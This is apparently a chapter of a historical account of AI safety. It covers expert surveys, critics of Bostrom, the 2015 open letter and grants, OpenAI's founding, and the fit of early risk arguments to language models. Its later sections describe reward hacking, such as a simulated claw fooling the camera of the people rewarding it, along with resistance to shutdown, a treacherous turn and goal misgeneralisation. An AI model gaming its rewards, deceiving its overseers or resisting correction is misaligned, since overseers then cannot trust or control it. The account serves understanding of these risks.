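The last column assumes that such a machine will exist at some point. Across all the groups, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that it would exist by 2022, an even chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Opinions varied widely, and a few people chose dates many centuries away, which pushed the mean date for an even chance to 2081. The median probability that superintelligence would follow was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. The most-cited authors put these at 5 and 50 per cent. Most respondents therefore did not expect a fast takeoff.

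About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised, and these groups gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe than the two technical groups. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". If others didn't reply for the same reason, the predicted dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered, too few to show whether this was the case.

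An older poll shows how much the choice of respondents and questions can matter. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41 per cent of the 123 respondents thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought it would take more than fifty years. Doing most jobs is a lower standard than simulating every aspect of intelligence, but this can hardly explain the whole difference.

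Still, the answers of the most-cited authors are harder to dismiss than the overall figures. They had no particular tie to Bostrom, yet they gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 and, on average, an 8 per cent probability of an existential catastrophe. With only 29 replies, the 8 per cent figure is rough, but the subject would deserve research even if the true probability were many times lower.

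The survey also asked which approaches might contribute most to such a machine. Respondents could tick several, and 40 per cent ticked neural networks, slightly fewer than ticked cognitive science, computational neuroscience or "integrated cognitive architectures". Large datasets and faster hardware each got a little over a third. The first invitations went out in November 2012, just after AlexNet's win, and these researchers evidently did not yet think it would decide the field's direction. The answers to this question call for some caution, though, because nearly 18 per cent ticked "no method will ever contribute", while only 4 per cent said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 50 per cent.

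The median date in expert surveys moved later over the next few years, even as deep learning advanced. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reported that in a larger survey in 2016 the median answer to the most similar question was 2057, while the earlier surveys it knew of had medians between 2035 and 2050. The 2016 survey asked different people, so individual researchers may well have moved their dates earlier. But there is no sign that the growing attention to superintelligence after 2014 came from a general belief among experts that it was now closer.

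### The forecast for Go

Bostrom noted in the book that Go programs had been improving by about one dan (a step on the players' ranking scale) a year. He wrote that if this continued, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade, or around 2024. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, about eight years sooner.

Bostrom had made the forecast conditional on the trend, and the trend did not continue. Go programs of that period chose their moves mainly by playing out large numbers of quick simulated games, and people were improving that method by a dan a year. DeepMind added deep networks to it. Specialists had also expected it to take another decade for programs to beat the best human players, so Bostrom was no worse informed than they were. But he had argued at length that progress in AI might be sudden, and he still based his Go forecast on the recent rate of improvement.

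Experts made similar mistakes about computer vision. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said that it would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years, before programs could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He conceded that human intelligence might work the same way, in which case he had been wrong.

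### From April 2014 to November 2015

The first prominent warning of 2014 appeared before Bostrom's book. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote with Stuart Russell, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The film *Transcendence*, with Johnny Depp, about a superintelligent machine, prompted the article. The *Independent* printed it on 1 May, but it was already circulating by 22 April, when the blogger Eugene Wei quoted it in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

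The four scientists compared humanity to people who receive a message from a superior alien civilisation, "We'll arrive in a few decades", and reply that they will leave the lights on. They did not mention Bostrom's coming book, but they named his institute and MIRI among four nonprofit institutes doing serious research on the question. They also said that AI was progressing rapidly, and pointed to self-driving cars, the program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri. This progress made the subject timely, and the article could direct readers to small groups founded years earlier.

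Reviews followed in July and August. The *Guardian*'s reviewer stressed that even the most sophisticated machines were intelligent in only a limited sense, and that hopes for more had first been disappointed in the 1960s, but thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility. The *Economist* found much speculation built on plausible conjecture, but considered the book valuable even though the prospect seemed remote. Both reviewers recommended the book for its argument, and neither thought that AI was about to arrive.

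In early August, Elon Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Newspapers reported the remark immediately. The book ranked seventeenth on that month's *New York Times* list of bestselling science books, which was good for a difficult book from a university press, though more modest than "bestseller" suggests. On 22 September, Bostrom spoke at DeepMind.

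In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. Bostrom gave a talk at the TED conference in March, and later that month Bill Gates recommended the book at a forum in China. Gates said of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" The *New Yorker* published its profile of Bostrom on 23 November, sixteen months after the book came out.

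By the end of 2020 the book had sold more than 250,000 copies worldwide and was available in 31 languages, according to *AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to Britain's national assessment of research. This is the best sales figure available. Universities gain from reporting large effects in these submissions, but a count of copies is easy to check. The case study's claim that the book had "reached over 7,000,000 people" is weaker, because that number matches how many times people had played the TED talk, 4.8 million on TED's own site and 2.2 million on YouTube.

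The university credited the book itself, which it said had "sparked a worldwide debate". Brundage also called it more up to date, clear, rigorous and comprehensive than earlier conference papers, edited volumes and journalism, including Barrat's. He had an interest in the subject and joined Bostrom's institute the following year, but the comparison with Barrat is fair. Bostrom's book set out the problem in a form that other researchers could use and criticise.

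Khatchadourian thought the book had "struck a nerve" perhaps partly because AI had recently made striking advances and everyday technology seemed more and more intelligent. Others linked the book to this progress directly. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* discussed the question in the context of "a revolution in machine intelligence", with programs that labelled photographs and taught themselves Atari games. The Irish Times' *Web Log* presented Bostrom's warning alongside Google's and Facebook's efforts to build programs that play Go.

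The order of events suggests that both explanations are partly right. The first reviewers and Musk responded to the book's argument in the summer of 2014, when most people outside the field had not yet seen what deep learning could do. Later journalists had new achievements to report, and they could draw on the book to explain what those achievements might lead to. Musk's recommendation also brought Bostrom's book publicity that Barrat's never had.

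### The sceptics

Khatchadourian noticed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". His objection was mainly about time. He said no responsible person expected anything remotely like true AI within five or ten years, though most computer scientists would see no reason to rule it out within a million. He thought the rate of progress was what mattered, and he wanted evidence about it. Edward Feigenbaum, a retired Stanford professor, thought it ridiculous to discuss the subject so early because AI was "eons away".

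Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel who had since become chief scientist at Baidu, made the same point when he said he did not worry about evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He said people might one day face that problem, but nobody had landed there yet, and there was more urgent work to do.

Brundage replied to such arguments that Bostrom's case could hold even if AI was far off, as long as the work on safety would take long enough that people should begin now. With human-level AI forty years away, researchers could wait at most ten years if learning to control it took thirty, but could safely wait for decades if it took five. Russell's answer also applied to Ng's comparison, because companies were spending billions of dollars to achieve the missing breakthroughs, while nobody was spending such sums to populate Mars.

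Russell also told AI researchers a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspapers the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that leading experts can quickly turn out to be wrong about what is impossible, but not that they are wrong about AI, since experts have also correctly dismissed many ideas.

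Etzioni argued that the problem was too remote to think about productively, which is a stronger objection than distance alone. He had reached this conclusion after examining the philosophical questions himself decades earlier. Research on a machine that nobody can yet describe may be useless for the machine that is eventually built. Bostrom's own fable illustrates part of this difficulty, because the sparrows who study how to tame owls have no owl to practise on.

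Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepted in his review that the risk was worth some thought but argued that Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine ethics. He argued that a superintelligence would have read everything people have written about right and wrong. Its makers, he suggested, could choose some admirable dead people and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the machine could not manipulate their opinions.

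Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that a system can understand an instruction without caring about it. A superintelligence would know what Gandhi would have disapproved of, but its makers have to give it the goal of acting on that knowledge while it is still too limited to understand what they mean. By the time it understands, it may already have another goal and a reason to keep it. This is a serious answer to the idea that intelligence will solve the problem by itself, though it assumes that the system acquires its goal before it can understand what its makers mean.

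Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at the University of Sheffield, raised a different complaint in 2016. He argued that the public now took machine learning and AI to be the same thing, so it read Bostrom's book as an account of machine learning and treated a philosopher as an authority on a technical field. This complaint was fair, since the book contains little about the methods that were then succeeding. Lawrence also preferred to define intelligence relative to a given task. If no single scale runs from mouse to Einstein and beyond, the picture of a machine moving rapidly up it loses much of its meaning. Bostrom could reply that he needs no such scale, since a machine that outperformed people at nearly every task that matters would be just as dangerous. FHI invited Lawrence to give a seminar and discuss his objections.

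In October of the same year, the software developer Maciej Cegłowski mocked the assumption that a more intelligent being can always get its way, pointing out that Einstein could not have put an unwilling cat into a carrier. The example works well against anyone who treats intelligence as magic, but Bostrom was comparing species. He often observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas. People as a species also decide what happens to cats, through vets, fences and breeding.

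Several of those who doubted that AI was coming soon were still pessimistic about what would happen if it came. In 2015 Khatchadourian went with Bostrom to a meeting of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London, where Geoffrey Hinton told Bostrom that he expected no true AI before 2070. Hinton thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", without offering the standard justifications. Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such a machine, and Hinton answered that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

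## The 2015 conference, open letter and first large grants

In January 2015, after a private conference in Puerto Rico, an open letter recommended research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Hinton, who told Bostrom that he expected no true AI before 2070, signed it. So did Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Oren Etzioni, none of whom was known for worrying about superintelligence. Ten days after the conference, Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research the letter recommended.

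### The conference in Puerto Rico

Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014 to reduce large risks from technology. It held its first conference on AI in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, with support from Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge project that Martin Rees had helped set up. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes the programme and a group photograph whose caption lists about eighty people.

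The participants from industry were DeepMind's three founders, the two founders of the AI start-up Vicarious, Google's general counsel, Musk, and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet. Stuart Russell, the machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, and several economists and lawyers came from universities. Bostrom came with colleagues from Oxford, and Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser came from MIRI. Vernor Vinge and Robin Hanson also attended. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) show how closely that institute was tied to MIRI. János Kramár, one of the local organisers, had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, in the summer of 2010. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are not listed among the participants, so Sutskever and DeepMind's founders were the main representatives of deep learning.

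Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was on the scientific organising committee. Nine of its eleven members were AI researchers or founders of AI companies, including Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Accepting an invitation from this committee was much less risky for a researcher's reputation than accepting one from MIRI would have been.

The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. They left two hours free each afternoon for discussion on the beach. The talks began with law, economics and the prospects for human-level AI, and participants had to hold questions about machines' goals until a session on the second evening, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at it, and Yudkowsky, Vinge, Shane Legg and Murray Shanahan joined the panel discussion.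 Six years earlier, a panel of Selman's had reported on the intelligence explosion without mentioning Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

The discussions were private, so the best evidence of what participants agreed on is what they signed afterwards. According to a text carried by Pressenza, an online news agency, most of the AI researchers present guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. There are no figures in the text, but the guess fits Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the most-cited AI authors had given even odds of human-level AI by 2050.

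### What the letter asked for

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates the letter to 11 January and counts over 70 signatories at that point. A week later the letter had more than 4,000, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and the total eventually passed 11,000.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is only a few paragraphs long. The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that it might help to end disease and poverty, and that research should also aim at "avoiding potential pitfalls". Their main demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "extinction", "existential risk" or "superintelligence".

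This wording made the letter easy to sign. People who feared that a superintelligence would kill everyone could agree that AI systems must do what people want, and so could people whose only concern was that driverless cars stop at red lights. Etzioni, who called the fear of AI a "Frankenstein complex", could sign without contradicting himself. Other signatories included Steve Omohundro, a researcher at the company behind CYC, and the head of Nvidia, which makes graphics cards. The signatures are good evidence that AI researchers now considered safety a respectable subject, but they don't show how many signatories expected a catastrophe.

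A longer document accompanied the letter. Russell, the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey and Tegmark drafted it, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, started with problems that nobody could call science fiction, such as unemployment, privacy and who should pay when a driverless car crashes. They then divided the technical work into four parts:

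- *Verification* asks whether the system meets its formal specification.
- *Validity* asks whether a system that meets its specification might still do something unwanted.
- *Security* deals with deliberate interference by outsiders.
- *Control* asks whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

The paper illustrates the difference between verification and validity with an example from Russell's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If there are 50 grams of dirt on the floor, a robot that cleans it up once scores 50, while one that then tips it out and cleans it up nine more times scores 500. An engineer could prove that the second robot meets its specification, but the specification is wrong because the goal should have been a clean floor. This is the same kind of mistake as in Bostrom's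 paperclip example, but on a scale familiar to programmers.

The document's long-term part applied the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that few researchers could be very confident that the probability of such systems was negligible, and that even a small probability justified modest spending on research, just as people insure their houses without expecting them to burn down. They did not claim that such systems were coming soon. Their argument persuades only if the research would reduce the risk, and Karnofsky had criticized the Singularity Institute on this point in 2012.

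"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also presented Omohundro's switch-off argument as a research problem. It recommended work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being turned off or given a different task, and on what kind of utility function might produce such a system. It discussed the intelligence explosion last, next to a quotation of the 2009 panel's doubts about it, so a sceptical reader could accept nearly everything in the document before reaching the claim that had started the field.

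### The July letter on weapons

In July 2015 FLI published another open letter, which people often confuse with the January one. It concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, and its signatories wanted a ban on offensive ones that lack meaningful human control. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for people who follow philanthropy, reports more than 20,000 signatures.

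The two letters are easy to confuse because the same institute organised both, and Musk and Stephen Hawking signed both. But the January signatories asked for research, and the priorities document listed as open questions whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough for a ban and whether a ban would work. The July signatories had decided that weapons should be banned. They feared an arms race between people using machines that worked as intended, so their letter is little evidence of whether scientists believed humans could lose control of AI.

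### Musk's money and the 37 grants

Musk's gift became public on 15 January. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would fund technical research on AI, and the rest would fund work in economics, law, ethics and policy. Musk said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers considered safety important. He had been publicly calling AI dangerous since the previous August, so the letter probably gave him a credible place to spend the money and did not change his view of the danger.

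FLI invited proposals and received nearly 300. On 1 July it announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, gives examples:

- Three projects on how AI systems could learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour
- A project at MIRI on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values
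- A project on making AI systems explain their decisions to people
- Studies of AI's economic effects and of human control over weapons
- A joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on policy

Dietterich, then president of AAAI, won a grant to study how a learning system can detect situations its designers did not foresee. The tank-spotting network in Yudkowsky's story lacked this ability. Press coverage was less restrained than the letter, and Fortune (2015) presented the programme as an effort to prevent calamities caused by AI.

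Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million. The rest came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that had grown out of Karnofsky's GiveWell and had named AI a priority in March 2015. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that its staff read the applications, decided that good ones would go unfunded without more money, and added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's technical adviser Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that might otherwise have been eliminated in the first round. Ten of them advanced and four won grants.

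The field's first large grant programme divided $7 million among 37 teams over three years. This was about $63,000 a team per year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the method then transforming AI, was under-represented among the winners.

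Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the results after a year and a half. Dewey, who had helped FLI run the programme before he joined Open Philanthropy, judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow and nine more promising. Six grants had gone to policy and strategy, and eight to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway. FLI credited the programme with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers might describe their existing work as safety research to get the money, which counts of papers cannot rule out.

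The programme's influence on other funders may have mattered more. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the foundation to include similar language in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. That grant was more than four times the size of the whole 2015 round.

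### How much the field spent

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) has the only yearly series that covers this period. It counts the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, and assigns money to the year the work took place rather than the year a donor promised it.

| Year | Estimated spending | Main reasons for the change |
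|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all at FHI and MIRI |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | MIRI grew, and a few researchers in industry began work |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Teams began spending the FLI grants; DeepMind and OpenAI hired |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | New university centres opened |

No comparable series exists for the years before 2014. Earlier totals were presumably lower, since the Singularity Institute's fundraising appeals were small and few other organisations spent anything on the problem.

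Spending nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, but the estimates are rough. They leave out mainstream research on verification and similar subjects, some of which may have been just as useful. They also assume that every researcher in industry cost $300,000 a year, so when someone moved from a nonprofit to DeepMind, as several people did in 2016, recorded spending rose even if the amount of research stayed the same. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's own deep learning group, had about one each.

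Later estimates use different definitions, so they are not exactly comparable with the earlier figures. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites about $40 million from effective altruist donors in 2019, and an estimate by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The $6.56 million for 2016 was about 1 per cent of what Google had paid for DeepMind two years earlier.

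### OpenAI

Sam Altman and Musk began planning a new AI laboratory in the first half of 2015, and that December they announced OpenAI as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Sutskever, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, became its research director. The founders wrote in their announcement that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, or how much it could harm society if people built or used it badly.

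Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the suit made some of the founders' correspondence public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if somebody other than Google did it first. In a June email exchange, Altman proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals (exhibits collected by The Verge, 2026). He called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", and wanted safety to be a leading requirement.

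Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI was founded essentially because of a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time. The emails are better evidence than his testimony, because he was recalling events from eleven years earlier and wanted to win the case. They support his account of the rivalry with Google and the concern for safety, but his reasons for preferring a nonprofit are less clear. PBS reported that OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about emails from before the founding in which he considered an ordinary for-profit company. The advisory jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, which puts Musk's contributions at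 $38 million.

Altman's plan to spread the technology widely was a reasonable defence against one company owning a superintelligence and using it selfishly. But if nobody can control the machine, more laboratories mean more chances for someone to make a fatal mistake, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2001. OpenAI's founders could reply that a race had already started and that a careful competitor was better than none. Much the same reasoning had led Legg to start DeepMind.

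### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

By 2016 safety research had money and a respectable name, but a machine learning researcher who wanted to work on it still had little to start from. MIRI's agenda was mostly mathematics with little connection to deep learning. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Most of them worked at Google Brain or OpenAI. Steinhardt and Christiano had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Amodei had helped choose the grants.

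"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. It argued that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Its main example, an office cleaning robot, illustrated five problems, each of which has a counterpart in the older writing on superintelligence.

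| Problem | The cleaning robot | An older version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Bostrom's machine turns the solar system into a calculator |
| Reward hacking | It covers up a mess so that it sees none | Omohundro's chess robot raises its count of wins without playing |
| Scalable oversight | It must learn what to throw away without asking about every object | Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky that people cannot check a plan with thousands of consequences |
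| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Yudkowsky's warning that a powerful AI may not allow a second attempt |
| Distributional shift | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory | The network that learned to recognise cloudy days instead of tanks |

In an example with invented numbers, the robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across the room and loses one point for each second it takes. The direct route takes four seconds and breaks the vase, for a score of 6. The route around the vase takes six seconds, for a score of 4. The robot breaks the vase because its reward doesn't account for it. Its designers could subtract 5 points for a broken vase, which would lower the direct route's score to 1, but they would then have to add a penalty for every other object in the building.

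Amodei and his colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version penalizes any difference from how the room looked at the start, but this gives the robot a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Someone still has to decide how to measure the difference, since a broken vase should count for more than a few moved specks of dust. Bostrom had faced the same difficulty when he discussed giving a superintelligence a modest goal with little effect on the world. Machine learning researchers could now test answers on a simulated robot.

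This was a gain because experiments could show that an idea failed. The paper was much less useful for studying Bostrom's treacherous turn, because no cleaning robot in 2016 could plan to deceive its makers, so there was nothing to experiment on.

### How machine learning researchers reacted

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was starting his doctorate at about this time, has said that his colleagues often dismissed *Superintelligence* as "philosophy". Russell's standing helped less than Krueger had hoped, because deep learning researchers discounted him as a representative of good old-fashioned AI, the hand-written kind that their methods were replacing. Krueger thinks the leaders of deep learning were also reluctant to hear that their long-neglected method might be dangerous just as it was succeeding.

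He remembers the mockery mostly giving way to politeness in 2016, and credits *Concrete Problems* and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Steinhardt ran a workshop at one such conference that year with support from the FLI grants. Bengio moved from calling the concern nonsense to thinking a few people should probably study it, though he still considered other problems more urgent.

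When strangers at conferences asked Krueger what he worked on, he told them he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision or another subject. If he asked whether they worried about it too, they said not really. He felt they were treating him like a cult member whose beliefs it was kinder not to discuss.

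This is one man's memory, written about ten years later, and he shared the concern that his colleagues ignored. But it fits the wording of the open letter, which asked researchers to endorse safety research without asking them to believe in the danger. Some researchers also objected that talk of extinction distracted people from harm AI was already doing. Krueger traces the later quarrel between "AI safety" and "AI ethics" to that objection.

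## Whether the early arguments fit deep learning systems

People who read *Superintelligence* after 2014 were also reading news about programs that had mastered Atari games and Go. But the book's arguments took shape between 2001 and 2012, when their proponents mostly pictured a machine that maximised an explicit goal and might suddenly become far more capable than its rivals. The language models that made AI famous in the 2020s, such as ChatGPT, are built quite differently.

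### How companies build a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. In pre-training, it works through a large part of the writing on the internet and gives every possible next word a probability. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each word is

loss = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right word. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of France is", the loss is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. To keep reducing the loss over billions of sentences, the network has to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal about what people want and disapprove of, because people write about these things constantly.

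A pre-trained network will continue any text, helpful or not. Users can steer it with a prompt, which Burden and colleagues describe as extra context that explains the task, gives instructions or provides examples. Companies also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network learns from people's comparisons to give each answer a score *r* such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

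If answer A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time, rising to 95 per cent if A scores three points more. The company then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Since about 2024, companies have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

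| What the early work mostly assumed | How language models are made |
|---|---|
| Programmers write the goal into the machine | Text, human comparisons and task scores shape the behaviour; users add instructions in ordinary language |
| The machine maximises expected utility | Training adjusts a network to predict words and then to score well; nobody writes a utility function for it to follow |
| One project's AI suddenly improves itself | Several companies make progress with more computing, more data and large research teams |

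The left-hand column simplifies what the early researchers believed. Yudkowsky never expected that someone could simply type in a goal and have it work, and his example of an AI that fills the solar system with smiling faces was about a trained machine. In a 2006 mailing-list exchange, he told Bill Hibbard that the problem he was describing applied to supervised learning and reinforcement in general. Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem. The early researchers had therefore considered learned goals, but they had no trained system capable enough to settle the argument.

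### Which comes first, the ability or the goal

Ben Garfinkel, who worked in the field at FHI, said in his 2018 talk to effective altruists, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, that the published case for the risk of a catastrophic AI accident was thinner than its influence suggested. The case consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, and most of it predated the rise of deep learning. It relied on thought experiments and loose concepts such as "optimisation power". Hardly any sceptical experts had replied to it point by point.

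Garfinkel retold the paperclip story with a factory owner who receives a finished superintelligence and then gives it a written goal. He objected that machine learning tends to work in the opposite order. Researchers first choose how to give feedback, and the system becomes capable under the guidance of that feedback. Nobody can write down exactly what humans prefer, but nobody can write down exactly how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter either, and people have trained machines to do both. He saw no clear reason why human preferences should be so much harder to learn.

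His description fits AlphaGo, which learned from wins and losses, better than it fits language models. Pre-training gives a language model broad abilities before anyone rewards it for being helpful, which partly restores the old order of building ability first and directing it later. But by the time those rewards begin, the model has already learned a lot about what people want.

Rob Bensinger's reply to Ernest Davis assumed that a machine would get its goal before it could understand its makers. In a language model, much of that understanding comes before the training that shapes its behaviour, which weakens the reply.

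Garfinkel did not consider his objections decisive, and he still thought AI safety was among the best areas to work in. He also warned about "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing. He said such a community should suspect itself of motivated reasoning. This is a fair test to apply to the newer arguments. According to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a Future of Humanity Institute page about a later interview, he found some of them plausible.

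### The dispute over GPT-4 and human values

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who worked on AI forecasting, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He started with their own examples. In an essay about wishes, Yudkowsky imagined someone who asks a genie-like device to get his mother out of a burning building, and the device hurls her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI.

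GPT-4 doesn't make that kind of mistake very often. Someone who asks it how to fill a cauldron gets sensible instructions, and if asked whether flooding the room would be acceptable, it says no. Barnett separated three things that a machine might do:

- It might *understand* human values, in the sense of predicting what people will approve of.
- It might *state* them on request, so that people could use its answers to judge any outcome.
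- It might *care* about them and act on them.

He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them. He argued that MIRI's researchers had said it would be hard to produce a usable description of what people value, but GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. A programmer who needs a "human value function" could have the program query a language model, which takes very little code.

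Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a person would give a thumbs-up to. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, and predicting them well does not put it there. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful parts but would not solve the main problem. Another participant pointed out that a program could just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger would be slower than the AI and lack the context, while a language model could be part of the system itself.

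The documents Barnett quoted give each side some support. MIRI's technical agenda of 2017 says that even if a system can work out the intended goal, its makers must still build it to pursue that goal. This is Yudkowsky's position, stated years before GPT-4. But the same agenda calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's intentions in machine-readable form, and Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". One of Yudkowsky's colleagues also conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early.

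Barnett therefore seems right that one part of the problem turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, and Yudkowsky is right that he did not consider that part the hardest. Yudkowsky also thought deep learning had made the outlook much worse overall, because nobody can read a network's goals from its weights. He thought the success of language models improved the outlook only slightly.

### When the reward is wrong

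In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Richard Ngo of OpenAI and his colleagues Chan and Mindermann (2022) rebuilt the argument for AI risk without the older assumptions. They observed that most earlier writing had used abstract concepts from classical AI, and asked what could go wrong if a company built AGI by pre-training a large network and then correcting it with human feedback.

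Ngo and colleagues began with *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. In one experiment, people watched through a camera and rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp it. This happened because people could reward only what they saw, even though nobody had written down a bad goal. Ngo and colleagues argued that punishing such tricks may teach a capable system to use subtler ones, because people can penalize only the tricks they notice.

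A system can also learn the wrong goal even when every reward is correct. In a simple game, a program earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always sensible. When the researchers gave it more keys than boxes, it went on skilfully collecting keys it could not use, because it had learned to value a means to the intended goal. This is the same fault as in Yudkowsky's story about the tanks, except that here it affected what the program pursued as well as what it recognised.

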